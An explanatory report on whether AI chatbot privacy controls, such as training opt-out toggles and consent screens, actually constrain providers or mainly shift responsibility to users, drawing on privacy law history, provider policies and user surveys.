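# User-facing controls over AI systems: do they limit providers or move responsibility to users?

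## What are user-facing controls, and what can they do?

User-facing controls are the settings, consent screens and approval requests through which people state a choice about an AI product. Many chatbots, for example, have a switch with a label such as "use my chats for training". Suppose a woman who has been asking a chatbot about her health turns this switch off. The company may then keep all her conversations out of the training data for its next model, keep out only some of them, or carry on as before. The switch also affects people who never touch it. If her brother's conversations end up in the training data, the company can reply that he could have refused.

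Do controls like this mainly limit what providers do, or mainly settle who takes the blame afterwards? A provider is the company that builds or operates an AI product and decides what the product does with users and their data. People asked this question about privacy notices and cookie banners long before they asked it about chatbots, and much of the evidence comes from those earlier controls.

Four kinds of control are common. A toggle in a settings menu has no effect until the user finds it. A consent screen interrupts the user to ask for agreement, typically at sign-up or when the terms change. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before an AI agent takes it. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on the user's behalf, such as editing files or sending email. A parental setting lets a parent decide what a child's account may do, so the person who makes the choice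 is not the person it applies to.

A control's default, meaning what happens if the user does nothing, matters more than how the control looks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, drew the usual distinction in *Privacy Online*, its 1998 report to Congress, between opt-out, where a practice continues until the user refuses, and opt-in, where it starts only after the user agrees. The same toggle can be either, depending on whether the provider ships it on or off.

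### Two effects that can come apart

A control constrains the provider to the extent that it changes how the provider acts. It shifts responsibility to the extent that it moves blame, legal liability or the work of preventing harm from the provider to the user. A control can have both effects, one of them, or neither.

| | Responsibility moves to the user | Responsibility stays with the provider |
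|---|---|---|
| The provider acts differently | An opt-out toggle for training that the provider honours. It leaves out the chats of those who refuse and treats everyone else as having agreed. | Training is off until a user switches it on, and the provider has to prove that the user did so. |
| The provider acts as before | A line in the terms under which anyone who keeps using the service agrees to everything in them. The provider can cite it later. | A switch for a practice that the provider had already dropped, which nobody mentions again. |

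A toggle that the provider honours is hard to classify because it limits what the provider can do to users who opt out, but moves responsibility to users who never noticed it.

Measuring how much a control constrains a provider also requires deciding what would happen without it. If the provider would have trained on every conversation anyway, a toggle that excludes some of them benefits users. If the law forbade the use unless people agreed, each click on an "agree" button expands what the provider may do. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for the way consent makes legitimate what would otherwise be wrong. In such a case the constraint comes from the law requiring consent, and it is visible only in what happens to people who refuse.

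### Where notice and choice came from

Most of today's controls descend from notice and choice, the regulatory approach under which a company may use data if it discloses the use and lets people refuse or leave. That approach grew out of a much stricter proposal in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, published in 1973 by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The committee worried that computers made it easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems, and proposed a federal code with five principles. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record holds and how it is used, to stop information gathered for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct errors. Record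 keepers must ensure that the records are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

Only one of the five principles involves consent, and the last binds the record keeper regardless of what the individual does. The committee wanted all five enforced through criminal penalties and civil remedies. It did not object to people trading some privacy for a benefit, as long as both sides helped set the terms.

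The FTC's 1998 report also had five principles, but notice now came first as "the most fundamental", followed by choice, access, security and enforcement. The Commission expected both notice and choice to be easy online, with companies posting a disclosure and users exercising choice "by simply clicking a box". But when FTC staff looked at 674 commercial US websites that March, 92% collected personal information, 14% gave any notice about it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

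According to Solove, businesses first adopted privacy notices voluntarily, and the FTC gave the notices some force by treating a broken promise in one as a deceptive trade practice. This held companies only to their own promises, so a company that promised little was barely constrained. In 1999, Congress extended the approach to financial law with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires banks to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. A year later, the FTC concluded that self-regulation was not enough and that legislation was necessary. In December 2010, FTC staff wrote that the model had led to "long, incomprehensible privacy policies that consumers typically do not read" (quoted in Cranor, 2013). Even so, about a dozen states had passed privacy laws based on the same model by 2023.

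European lawmakers started with a similar approach but moved in the opposite direction. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. Until 2009, according to a summary by the software vendor Passiro, EU rules only required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. An amendment that year required sites to get consent before storing any cookie they do not strictly need. Sites responded with cookie banners, but they have not consistently followed the choices people make in them.

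### What counts as valid consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has the most exacting definition of consent in wide use. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made through a statement or another clear affirmative act. The data subject is the person the data describe.

Consent is not free if people have no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment", according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*. It must also be specific, so a company that wants data for several purposes has to obtain agreement to each. To give informed consent, a person must know at least who is asking and why. Consent must also be unambiguous, which excludes silence, inactivity and boxes that the company has ticked in advance, according to recital 32 of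 the regulation, quoted in Deceptive Design's *GDPR Recital 32*. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery with a preselected checkbox for cookies. The judges held that consent requires active behaviour, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports their conclusion that a box users must untick to refuse does not obtain valid consent.

Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented, to write the consent request in clear language and keep it separate from other matters, and to let people withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal normally applies only to future use of the data, so the company's earlier use stays lawful.

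A provider can avoid these conditions by not relying on consent. The GDPR has six lawful grounds for using personal data, and one of them is the company's own "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the person. AI companies often rely on this ground already to train models, although lawyers dispute whether they may. In October 2026 the member states' governments, in the Council of the EU, agreed to add a provision to the GDPR applying this ground to the development and operation of AI systems, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The Council's text is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. If the provision survives, any training switch that a provider offers Europeans on this basis will be an opt-out, and the conditions for consent will not apply when a user does nothing. The same text would help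 users slightly on cookies by making sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

### Can people manage this many choices?

Opt-in and opt-out both leave the decision with the individual, and the best-known objection applies to both. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, used the term "privacy self-management" for any regime in which the law gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of their data. He thought such rights were necessary but argued that they cannot achieve what lawmakers expect of them.

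Part of Solove's argument is psychological, because people do not read the notices and judge risks badly when they do. Shorter notices or better teaching might help with this, but the structural problems would remain even for a perfectly rational and well-informed person. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each of them separately. Harm often comes from combining pieces of data that different organisations gathered over years, each harmless when the person gave it away. Nobody can estimate that harm in advance, because the later uses are unknown when the person agrees. People also make these decisions one transaction at a time, while the harms and benefits add up across a life and across society. Solove (2021) later called managing one's privacy a "never-ending project that does not scale". He concluded that the law should regulate the architecture, meaning the way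 companies build and run their systems, instead of giving individuals more tasks.

The argument also applies to AI products, where one part of the problem is worse. A person who agrees to let a company record her voice for audiobooks cannot foresee all the speech that a model trained on the recordings could later be made to generate. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the scope problem.

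Solove criticizes consent, but he also gives serious reasons to keep it. Some people would happily give up data for a discount, some want an app to track their location because they find it useful, and some are content to get free services in exchange for advertising. A rule that fixes in advance which uses of data are allowed overrides all of these preferences, and it needs a regulator who knows better than the people themselves. In what he calls the consent dilemma, consent is mostly fictional, but abolishing it takes away choices that people value.

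When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted Solove's abstract on his blog in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (Schneier, 2013), a reader named Julien Couvreur replied that difficulty alone does not show that consent is the wrong model. He argued that people can hand the work to someone they trust, as ad blocker users do when they pick a ready-made filter list. Delegation is a fair answer to the number of choices. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share their data, works in a similar way. Delegation is a weaker answer to the aggregation problem, because the trusted party cannot foresee later uses either, and it does nothing to make a provider obey.

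By 2024 Solove had settled on a compromise. Companies would still ask for consent, but a "yes" would give them only a weak licence that regulators could challenge. Whatever the user had clicked, companies would also owe duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk. In the terms of the table above, he wants to keep the choice but shift less responsibility to users.

### How much can an opt-out stop?

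The dispute becomes easier to follow with a rough piece of arithmetic. The formula below is a bookkeeping device and comes from no study. It gives the share of unwanted use that an opt-out prevents:

share stopped = know × act × honoured × covered

"Know" is the share of unwilling people who know that the control exists. "Act" is the share of those people who use it. "Honoured" is the share of refusals that the provider obeys, and "covered" is the share of the unwanted use that the control applies to. The formula assumes that every unwilling person accounts for about the same amount of use. If heavy users are more likely to find the control, the true figure is higher.

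Suppose 1,000 people do not want a provider to train on their chats. In this invented example, 40% of them (400) know about the toggle, and 30% of those (120) switch it off. The provider honours 90% of these refusals, or 108. The toggle covers 70% of the use these people object to, perhaps because it leaves out chats that the provider keeps for safety review. It therefore prevents about 7.6% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7) of the use that the 1,000 people object to.

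Because the factors multiply, the result cannot exceed the smallest of them, and raising a factor that is already high achieves little. If the provider obeyed perfectly, the figure would rise only to 8.4%, while doubling the share of people who act would raise it to about 15%. Coverage can also shrink with time. Pistilli and Trevelin stress that the influence of personal data is very hard to remove from a model after training, so a person who refuses in June gets little protection from a model trained in May.

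The other 880 people never refused, so under notice and choice they have all consented. An opt-out that prevents less than a tenth of the unwanted use therefore lets the provider say that nearly nine in ten of the people who object to that use consented to it.

The invented figures for knowing and acting may be too high. Solove cites a survey from the early years of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act in which only 0.5% of bank customers had opted out of data sharing. Many customers presumably did not mind the sharing, so the rate among those who objected must have been higher. But if one customer in ten objected, and everyone who opted out came from that group, then only 5% of those who objected opted out. With the same values for the last two factors, the opt-out would have stopped about 3% of the sharing they objected to.

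If the provider ships the toggle switched off by default, nobody has to know about it or do anything, so the first two factors drop out and the share stopped is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. This makes the large assumption that the provider does not then talk or trick unwilling people into switching it on.

Real measurements point in the same direction. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and counted connections to trackers, the outside companies that record what visitors do. Visits from Germany and Spain, where tracking needs opt-in consent, set off 50.5% fewer connections on average than visits from the other eight countries. Australia and California, both opt-out, had the most. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the default from that of enforcement, because Germany and Spain are also the only two of the ten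 whose regulators the researchers rate as highly active. A smaller test on 36 of the sites better isolates the default's effect: for visits from Germany, leaving the cookie banner unanswered cut trackers by 48.5%. That reduction is large but well short of the full protection the law promises people who have not agreed to tracking.

A protective default also has a drawback that the formula omits. People who are willing to share their data have to find the switch and use it. With the same invented numbers, only 12% of them would, and the provider would lose the data of the other 88%, who had no objection to sharing it. Under either default, someone loses out when people don't notice the switch. But a provider that needs people to opt in has good reason to tell them about the switch and explain what they would get in return. A provider that benefits when people overlook the switch has no such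 reason.

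## What do the controls in AI products cover, and what do they leave to the provider?

Most large chatbots train on users' conversations by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked this for six US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and by some estimates they hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

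The researchers, from Stanford University, began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything about the chatbot. Because some of these documents were too general, they also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings menu linked to. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, and a colleague checked each person's labels. Most of the labels came from California's consumer privacy law, the broadest in the US. A few came from the GDPR, and the team added new ones for practices that neither law singles out, such as training on chats.

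All six companies appeared to train on their users' chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where Amazon tells users that it may keep and review their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Other companies wrote that they "may" train on chats, and the researchers assumed that they do unless they expressly ruled it out. That is reasonable, because a company that does not train on chats has good reason to say so. But this method only shows what the companies have left themselves free to do, and nobody can tell from the 28 documents which chats were used to train which model.

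OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic offered a clear way to opt out of training. Meta did not, and Amazon's documents did not mention one. The researchers contradict themselves about Google, listing an opt-out in their summary table but reporting in the text that there was no clear route to one. This is probably because Google had no separate training switch. Users could opt out only by stopping Google from saving their activity at all.

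Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats with no time limit. Google deleted chats after 18 months by default, but kept them for three years if human reviewers had read them. Google and OpenAI both disclosed that people read some chats, and warned users not to enter anything personal that they would not want others to see. This warning makes users responsible for protecting their own privacy, though they have to guess which of their chats a stranger will read. Removing account details from the chats helps only partly. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters in 2025 that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

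The companies had different policies on training on children's chats. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept under-18s, although it did not check ages at sign-up. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not address the question, and from this alone the researchers inferred that these three treat teenagers like adults. They therefore count four companies that appear to train on children's chats. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account decide whether a teenager's conversations are used for training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

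### The main chatbots at the end of 2026

Companies revise these terms often, so the table shows them as of the end of 2026, for personal accounts with three of the most widely used chatbots. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (August 2026). Google announced changes to Gemini in November, and McNeal (2026) expected them to reach users worldwide within weeks in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. The table therefore gives Gemini's terms before and after the changes.

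| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default? | Yes, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Yes, on the Free, Pro and Max plans | Yes, for adults |
| Where the setting is | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity"; from November, a separate training setting |
| Storage with training on | In the history until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in the training pipeline | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
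| Storage with training off | The same | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | August: 72 hours. November: the user can keep the history; with history off, about two months |
| Exceptions when training is off | Chats the user rates; sessions in a special-access programme for cybersecurity work; voice and coding environments, which have their own settings | Chats the user rates (kept 5 years); chats that safety systems flag (text kept up to 2 years, scores up to 7) | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; human review for safety; anonymised data |

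Google's November change lets people refuse training without losing their chat history, which the old switch did not allow. But when people turn history off so that Google keeps as little as possible, their chats now stay on its servers for about two months instead of three days.

Google also uses both kinds of default in Gemini. It trains on typed chats and on transcripts of conversations in Gemini Live, the voice mode, unless the user refuses. It trains on audio, video and screen recordings from Gemini Live only if the user agrees. For users in the EU and the UK, Google cites its legitimate interests as the legal ground for training on chats and the user's consent as the ground for training on recordings. Asking first is evidently feasible, since Google already does it for the recordings.

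Outside these three products, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a list compiled from vendors' pages, classified 15 of 27 AI tools as training by default in December 2026, including Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral and Perplexity. It classified Microsoft Copilot as not training by default. That conflicts with King and colleagues' reading of Microsoft's 2025 policies and with James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026), which in September still included Copilot among the assistants people might want to opt out of. Microsoft may have changed its policy, or the sources may describe different Copilot plans. Anyone who uses several of these tools has to find a separate setting in each, which is why guides such as EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) exist.

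### One conversation after the user says no

The woman who has been asking a chatbot about her health turns training off, and the next day she asks whether she can safely take two of her medicines together. The switch does its main job, which is to stop the company from using her ordinary new conversations to train its general models, but much else stays the same.

ChatGPT's training switch has no effect on saved chats, so OpenAI still stores a user's questions in her history until she deletes them. A separate "temporary" mode probably comes closer to what people imagine the switch does. It keeps chats out of both the history and the training data, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

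Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of misuse. *Is my data used for model training?* explains that if they flag a chat, Anthropic may use it to train models for its safety team even when the user has refused training. There is a good argument for this exception. Without it, anyone who wanted to misuse Claude could keep their chats out of the safety data by changing a setting, and the classifiers would have fewer examples of the people they most need to recognise. But users cannot tell how wide the exception is. Anthropic decides what the classifiers look for, and one of its stated reasons for wanting more training data is to make them less likely to flag harmless conversations. They evidently flag some already, and a question about combining medicines could easily be among them.

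OpenAI's exception for special access is narrower. It applies only to sessions of Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work that people have to join. To strengthen its safeguards, OpenAI may use what people type in those sessions to improve its models, even if they have turned training off.

People may read the conversation too. Google states that it uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public, even when a user has turned Keep Activity off. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Deleting the activity does not remove them, because Google unlinks chats from the account before sending them to reviewers. This hides the user's name from the reviewer but also prevents Google from finding the chat when the user wants it deleted.

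Suppose the chatbot then gets one of the medicines wrong, and she presses the thumbs-down button to report it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the entire conversation may go into training, including everything she typed about her health before the bad answer. Google collects her feedback along with the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files or connected-app data in them. The companies need context to see what went wrong, and Anthropic removes the user's ID before it uses the feedback. But a user who reports a dangerous answer gives up the protection she had asked for, at least for that conversation.

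Finally she deletes the chat. OpenAI and Anthropic both remove a deleted chat from the history at once and normally clear it from their systems within 30 days. But Anthropic stores any conversation that a user has rated for up to five years, so her thumbs-down there keeps a copy of this one. OpenAI keeps deleted chats longer if it has legal or security reasons. In 2025, for example, a judge in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told consumers that the order did not change their control over training. That was fair, but the training switch has little to do with storage, and a chat that never trains a model can still be used as evidence.

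The switch does not cover all data. ChatGPT's voice mode and the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have their own training controls, so a programmer who refuses training in the chat settings has not refused it for the Codex environments. Google tells users that their Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

### Why a refusal does not undo earlier training

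OpenAI promises people who opt out that it won't train on their new conversations. Anthropic also promises to exclude chats it has already stored from future training, but a user's data stays in training runs that have already started and in models Anthropic has already trained.

The reason lies in how training works. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error:

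new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. It depends on the text in the batch and on the current parameters. The woman's chat therefore affects one training step directly and every later step indirectly, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Deleting the chat from the company's files doesn't change the model's parameters. The company also can't subtract her contribution afterwards, since every later step would have been slightly different without it. To get exactly the model that would have existed without her chat, the company would have to train again from the point where the chat came in.

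Most chats have only a tiny effect on the finished model. But language models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, and King and colleagues point out that nobody can in practice isolate the effect of one piece of training data, so a user cannot find out whether hers mattered. Regulators have a blunt remedy that is far more powerful than an individual's toggle. The FTC has forced three companies that had used personal information for AI systems to delete the resulting algorithms along with the data, but as of 2025 it had not done this to a large chatbot developer.

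Because of this, the effect of a refusal depends heavily on when the user makes it. The best time to refuse is before the first chat, when a new user knows least about what she will end up telling the chatbot.

### How Anthropic changed its default in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user had, in its policy's words, "explicitly opted in". The other route into training was user feedback. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an earlier account of its practices, describes both routes and gives a ten-year retention period for data users provided through them.

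In August 2025 Anthropic announced new consumer terms. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as "giving users the choice" to let their data improve Claude. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up, which they could put off until 28 September, a deadline later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. The new terms applied to chats and coding sessions that a user started or resumed after accepting, so an old conversation stayed out of training unless the user resumed it.

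*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (The Verge, 2025) describes a pop-up with large text announcing an update to Anthropic's consumer terms and policies, and a big black "Accept" button. Below the button, smaller print about allowing Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions appeared next to a toggle that Anthropic had set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading further therefore agreed to both the new terms and the training.

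The toggle also determined how long Anthropic would keep the data. Anthropic would store chats for up to five years if users allowed training, and would keep the existing 30-day period if they refused. Anthropic said that longer storage would support its model development and safety work, but users who want to allow training and have their chats deleted sooner have to delete each chat themselves. The new terms also shortened the retention period for feedback from ten years to five.

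Anthropic's main reasons for the change were that more data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It added that it filters or obscures sensitive data and does not sell users' data to third parties. Some of the benefits of more data go to all users, including those who refuse. Any one person also loses almost nothing by refusing, since her own chats make almost no difference to how good the next model is. A company that asks first can therefore expect to get little data even from people who approve of the project. This is the best argument for an opt-out default, but Anthropic did not make it in its announcement.

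King and colleagues classify Anthropic's new arrangement as an opt-out, while Anthropic describes it as a choice. Strictly, it was neither opt-in nor opt-out, since a user who did nothing would eventually have lost access to Claude. But the toggle was preset to on, so users who clicked through quickly accepted that setting. Under the Planet49 ruling, accepting a preset toggle this way would not count as consent in the EU, though a company that relies on legitimate interests does not need consent.

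In July 2026, Anthropic summarised a later revision in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* and wrote that its commitments had not changed, including users' control over whether their conversations improve its models. This was accurate, since users had that control before September 2025 and still have it, but the default for those who don't use it had changed.

### Controls that come late or change later

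A provider can reverse a default and keep the control, as Anthropic did. In the summer of 2026, Google instead tied the control to a feature that people wanted. It emailed users that it would start training models on data from their history in Search, Maps, Flights, Hotels, Shopping, Translate and News. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that anyone who objected had to turn the history off. Many people missed the email, whose subject line did not mention AI. Besides typed searches, the history can include uploaded files, pictures taken with Google Lens and recordings of voice searches, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*.

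Users and privacy advocates complained, and in August a law firm announced that it was investigating. On 30 November, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets people refuse training without losing their history. Smalley notes that Google did not explain the reversal and that its post named only Search, Maps and Shopping, so it is unclear whether the new setting covers the other services. The timing suggests that the protests influenced Google more than users switching off their history did, though Google has not confirmed this.

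In August 2026 Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, introduced a setting that lets streamers keep their content out of generative AI training. Twitch permits training unless the streamer changes the setting. On 20 August a streamer from Connecticut filed a class action in San Francisco on behalf of everyone in the same position, complaining that the control came too late. According to *Twitch AI Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), the suit alleges that Twitch and Amazon had been feeding streams, recorded broadcasts, clips and chat logs into Amazon's generative AI since about 2024, without permission or payment. *Twitch and Amazon hit with lawsuit for training AI with streamers' content* (Chen, 2026) also reports the claim that Amazon never obtained the streamers' consent.

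The complaint also alleges that Twitch rewrote its terms of service on 12 August, the day it announced the opt-out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training*). The change was to the content licence, the clause under which streamers let Twitch use their material (Rijo, 2026, *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training*). These are the plaintiff's claims, and the case had gone no further than the complaint when Levine wrote, a week after the filing.

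If the claims are true, the new setting could do nothing about the two years of training already done, for the reasons given above, and it came with wording that may make future training easier to defend. But streamers also learned of the practice from it, and the lawsuit followed eight days later. Even a weak opt-out can help in this way, because a company that offers one has to admit that it trains on people's data, and that admission can prompt a challenge.

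### What business customers get

Companies that buy the same chatbots for their staff get much better terms. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, unless the organisation opts in to sharing it. Anthropic excluded its commercial plans from the 2025 change. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", as quoted in *Does Anthropic train on your data?*, a software vendor's guide.

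Anthropic's protection is stronger because it is a contractual ban, and a business could sue over a breach, whereas OpenAI describes a default that the customer can change. Consumers depend on terms of use they did not negotiate and on a setting that the provider can redesign after giving notice, as Anthropic did.

King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default and ordinary consumers do not. More precisely, the better terms go to customers who sign as an organisation. ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Claude Pro and Max are paid plans, but all of them have training on by default. Volunteers at anoni.net checked Google's help pages and found no distinction between free and paid plans (*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, 2026). The providers do not explain why organisations get better terms. The likely reason is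 that a hospital or law firm has secrets to keep and lawyers to read the contract, and would buy from someone else if the provider insisted on training, while individual users rarely have that leverage.

The consumer default is therefore a commercial decision, since the same companies develop and sell the same products to businesses without it. They could fairly answer that they can do without business data because consumers supply so much, and that excluding everyone's data might harm them more than excluding only business data does. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to check this.

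An employee with a business account gets the protection automatically, but she doesn't choose it herself. In a managed ChatGPT workspace, her employer's policies on retention and access apply to her chats, and she has to ask the workspace owner to delete her account.

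## Do people find, understand and use the controls?

The earlier calculation used invented figures for how many unwilling people know about an opt-out and how many of those use it. Researchers have begun to measure both for chatbots, and they could draw on plenty of evidence about older notices.

The regulators who built notice and choice assumed that people would read privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated how long that would take. They found that a typical policy on a popular website took about ten minutes to read, and multiplied this by the number of different sites an American visited in a year. The total was more than 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

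For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen searched the browsing records of a large panel of households for visits to software sellers in which someone opened the licence agreement. This happened in 55 of 120,545 visits, or about one in 2,200. Among visitors who seemed likely to buy something, the rate was still only one or two in a thousand, and most who opened the agreement did not stay on the page long enough to read much of it.

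Some economists had argued that a few customers who read the terms carefully are enough to protect everyone, because a seller who can't tell them from the rest has to offer terms that satisfy them. Bakos and his colleagues concluded that far too few people read the terms for this to work.

Reading looks much more common when researchers ask people about it. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month, and 24% reported having read its privacy policy or terms. That is more than a hundred times the rate among the likely software buyers. The two figures measure different things, since a person can read a policy once and then use the chatbot for years. But the gap is so large that some survey respondents probably overstated how much they had read, and they may have overstated other prudent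 habits too.

### How many people know about the training switch?

The largest survey of chatbot users on this point is Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Only 14% knew they could opt out of having their data used for training, and 77% were not sure. A few of the unsure may have had good reason, since about a fifth of the sample used Gemini, where King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out.

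Malki and colleagues found more awareness. In their study, 29% knew about the opt-out, but only 15 of the 211 participants (7%) had used it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied US adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Of those asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used it in such conversations.

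Many people do not know about the training either. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo benefits from this result because it markets a rival chat service as private, but Grosse and Ebert found even less awareness two years earlier.

| | Who answered | Knew that chats may train models | Knew that they could opt out | Had opted out |
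|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 weekly users, UK, 2024 | 36% | 14% | Not reported |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 monthly users, UK | 76% | 29% | 7% |
| Kwesi and colleagues | 354 people who use chatbots for emotional support, US | Not reported | Not reported | 14% of those asked about it |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 adults, including non-users, US, 2026 | 47% | Not reported | Not reported |

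The second column varies so much partly because the questions differed. Malki and colleagues explained what model training is, then asked whether participants had heard of companies using chats for it. Grosse and Ebert asked people whether they knew their own data could be used for training.

Lack of awareness is only part of why people don't opt out. In Malki and colleagues' survey, three-quarters of those who knew about the opt-out had not used it. Of all participants, 74% were only slightly concerned about training, or not at all. They worried much more about a chatbot tricking someone out of bank details, or a company selling predictions about their finances. A provider could fairly cite this as evidence that few people opt out because few people mind.

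That leaves 55 people who were more than slightly concerned. Even if all 15 people who had opted out were among them, only 27% of the group had acted. With the earlier example's values for the other two factors, the opt-out would stop at most about 17% of the training that these 55 people were worried about. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a small group in one survey, but it is not far above the invented 7.6%.

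People may also mind companies training AI on their conversations more once they know more about it. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with the practice. DuckDuckGo campaigns on the issue, so it may have described the practice less neutrally than the university researchers did. It also asked about discomfort, which is easier to admit to than concern.

### What happens when the switch is in view?

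Surveys can't show whether people would use a control if they came across it while working. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested this with ten computer science students at a US university. They built a working copy of ChatGPT's autumn 2024 interface, in which a settings menu behind the profile icon contained a switch for training and another for memory, the feature that lets a chatbot draw on earlier messages.

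The students did ordinary tasks with the chatbot, such as summarising emails and looking up a rule in a housing contract. The researchers had put names, addresses and social security numbers throughout the documents, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. Nobody looked for either switch in the first session. Eight of the ten pasted in most of the personal details without any sign of thinking about them.

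In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It had an option to disguise the details and buttons leading to the two switches. Eight students noticed the switches, and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory.

Ten students are too few to estimate how many ordinary users would do the same. The documents were also not their own, and the panel always came in the second session, when they had already practised. The panel was also framed as a privacy warning, so the students were reacting to more than its two buttons. The result without the panel is harder to dismiss, because computer science students are more likely than most people to know that such settings exist, and the switches were two clicks away.

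Even when people find a control, it may not lead them to share less, as two of the students show. One said she would opt out, but decided to keep sharing after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. Another opted out and then stopped disguising personal details, because he thought the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. He may have been right that it wouldn't train on his chats, but the setting doesn't stop the company from storing them or having people review them. Laura Brandimarte and colleagues named this the "control paradox" in 2013, after finding that people who feel in control of their information can end up disclosing more of it.

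The panel did not teach the students much about the switch either. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, reports what students, apparently the same ten, thought before and after the sessions. When asked beforehand how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT, two mentioned opting out of training. At least a week after the sessions, only one did. If this holds more widely, a provider that wants people to use a control has to keep showing it to them. How the screen presents the choice matters too, as the evidence on cookie banners shows.

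### Why the training opt-out confuses people

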